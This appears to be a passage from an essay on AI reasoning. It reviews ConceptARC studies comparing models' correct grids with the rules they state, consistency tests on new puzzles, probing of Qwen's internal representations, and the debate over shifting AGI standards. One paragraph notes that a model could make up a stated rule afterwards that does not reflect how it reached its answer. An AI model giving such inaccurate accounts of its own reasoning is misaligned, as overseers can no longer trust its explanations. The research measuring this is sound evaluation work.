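Teachers ask pupils to show their working because a pupil can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did something similar with three reasoning models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the set partly out of concern that the original ARC puzzles might be too hard to be useful. ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each of these 160 puzzles has three test grids, which Beger and colleagues count as separate puzzles, making 480 in total.

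The models had to produce the output grid and state the rule they had used. The researchers then sorted the rules by whether they captured the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit the examples at all.

In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. A typical person wrote that rule. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to find the values that occurred least often, sort them by size and return the second smallest. Its answer was correct, but the rule depends on the numbers the designers arbitrarily chose to represent the colours in the text version. With different numbers, the same rule could give the wrong colour.

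Beger and colleagues presented each puzzle both as a grid of numbers and as an image. These are the results with a medium amount of reasoning and access to the programming language Python. The two figures for the intended rule in text come from combining percentages that the paper gives separately for correct and incorrect grids:

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Image: correct grid | Image: intended rule |
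|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

On text, accuracy overstated how well o3 and Gemini grasped the concepts. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Claude was an exception, since it stated the intended rule on text as often as o3 did even though it scored 20 points lower, which a ranking by accuracy would not show. On images, accuracy understated all three models' grasp of the concepts, because they often stated the right rule and then failed to draw the grid.

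The comparison with people is somewhat uncertain. People solved 73% of the puzzles, but the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that went with their correct grids, and had no rules for the incorrect ones. o3 gave both a correct grid and an intended rule for 55% of all puzzles. For people, the figure is 54% if none of the unclassified rules was as intended, and about 67% if they were as intended as often as the classified rules. People also saw only images, so they couldn't have used the code numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if given numbers.

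A stated rule also may not be the one the model used. The stated rule matched the model's own grid over 90% of the time, but a model could make up a matching rule afterwards. When the researchers ran a sample of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of them. So one answer is weak evidence of how a model will approach the same puzzle next time.

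A harder check is whether the model can apply its rule again. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of three. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. They conclude that models struggle to apply a rule consistently.

Qwen probably found the right rule more often than the 23% suggests. A model that knew the rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would get all ten right only 60% of the time. If Qwen's correct answers had been scattered at random, its overall accuracy of 63% would have given it all ten right in about 1% of puzzles. The actual share was much higher, which suggests that Qwen understood some puzzles completely and others only partly. Qwen is a fairly small open model, and Mondorf and colleagues tested no people or leading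 commercial models.

They also recorded the numbers that represent each puzzle in each of Qwen's layers as it read the puzzle's examples, and checked which puzzles had similar representations. In the middle layers, puzzles that called for the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or removing an object, tended to have similar representations. A puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fell only to 72% after the researchers controlled for how similar the grids looked.

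This is evidence that the model represents something more abstract than the appearance of the grids, which Block's table doesn't do. Mondorf and colleagues haven't shown that the model uses these representations to find its answers, but they suggest testing this by changing the representations and seeing whether the answers change. Experiments like this could eventually show whether a machine gets its answers in something like the way we do, which is what Maudlin wants to know.

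### Moving the goalposts

Chen and colleagues accuse some sceptics of retreating every time a model succeeds and always predicting failure just beyond what it can already do. They call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" (quoted in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, 2026, a reader's page of excerpts from their article).

Sceptics can reply that when a machine passes a test without general intelligence, this shows that the test was poor. Hofstadter was right to change his standard and dismiss Deep Blue's success, because the machine clearly did nothing except play chess.

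The reply is less convincing when the machine's success is the only reason for rejecting the test, so it helps to ask whether anyone had noticed the fault beforehand. According to Jones and Bergen, critics were already saying in 1964 that the Turing test might be too easy because human judges are fallible, and Block published his objection in 1981. A sceptic who dismisses GPT-4.5's 73% on these grounds is repeating objections made decades before the result.

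Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite charge, that people who say AGI has arrived have lowered the standard. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that commercial incentives encouraged people to redefine it as success on benchmarks or in the economy. They are partly right, since the earliest uses of the term even covered physical tasks. But Chen and colleagues are open about what they leave out and explain why. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* defends a low standard by comparing today's models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could be programmed for almost any calculation. If general intelligence is like that, a system could have it and still be bad at many things.

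The charge of dogmatism is fairest against a sceptic whom no result could persuade. Feser accepts that no result could persuade him, because he thinks the question isn't empirical. Maudlin wouldn't be persuaded by answers alone, but he might be by evidence of how a machine produces them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current systems lack persistent goals, cope badly with novelty and can't transfer skills to a new domain without special tuning. These claims can all be tested, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues could say now which results would change their minds. If a model then achieved those results, they would find it much harder to argue that the test was flawed all along.
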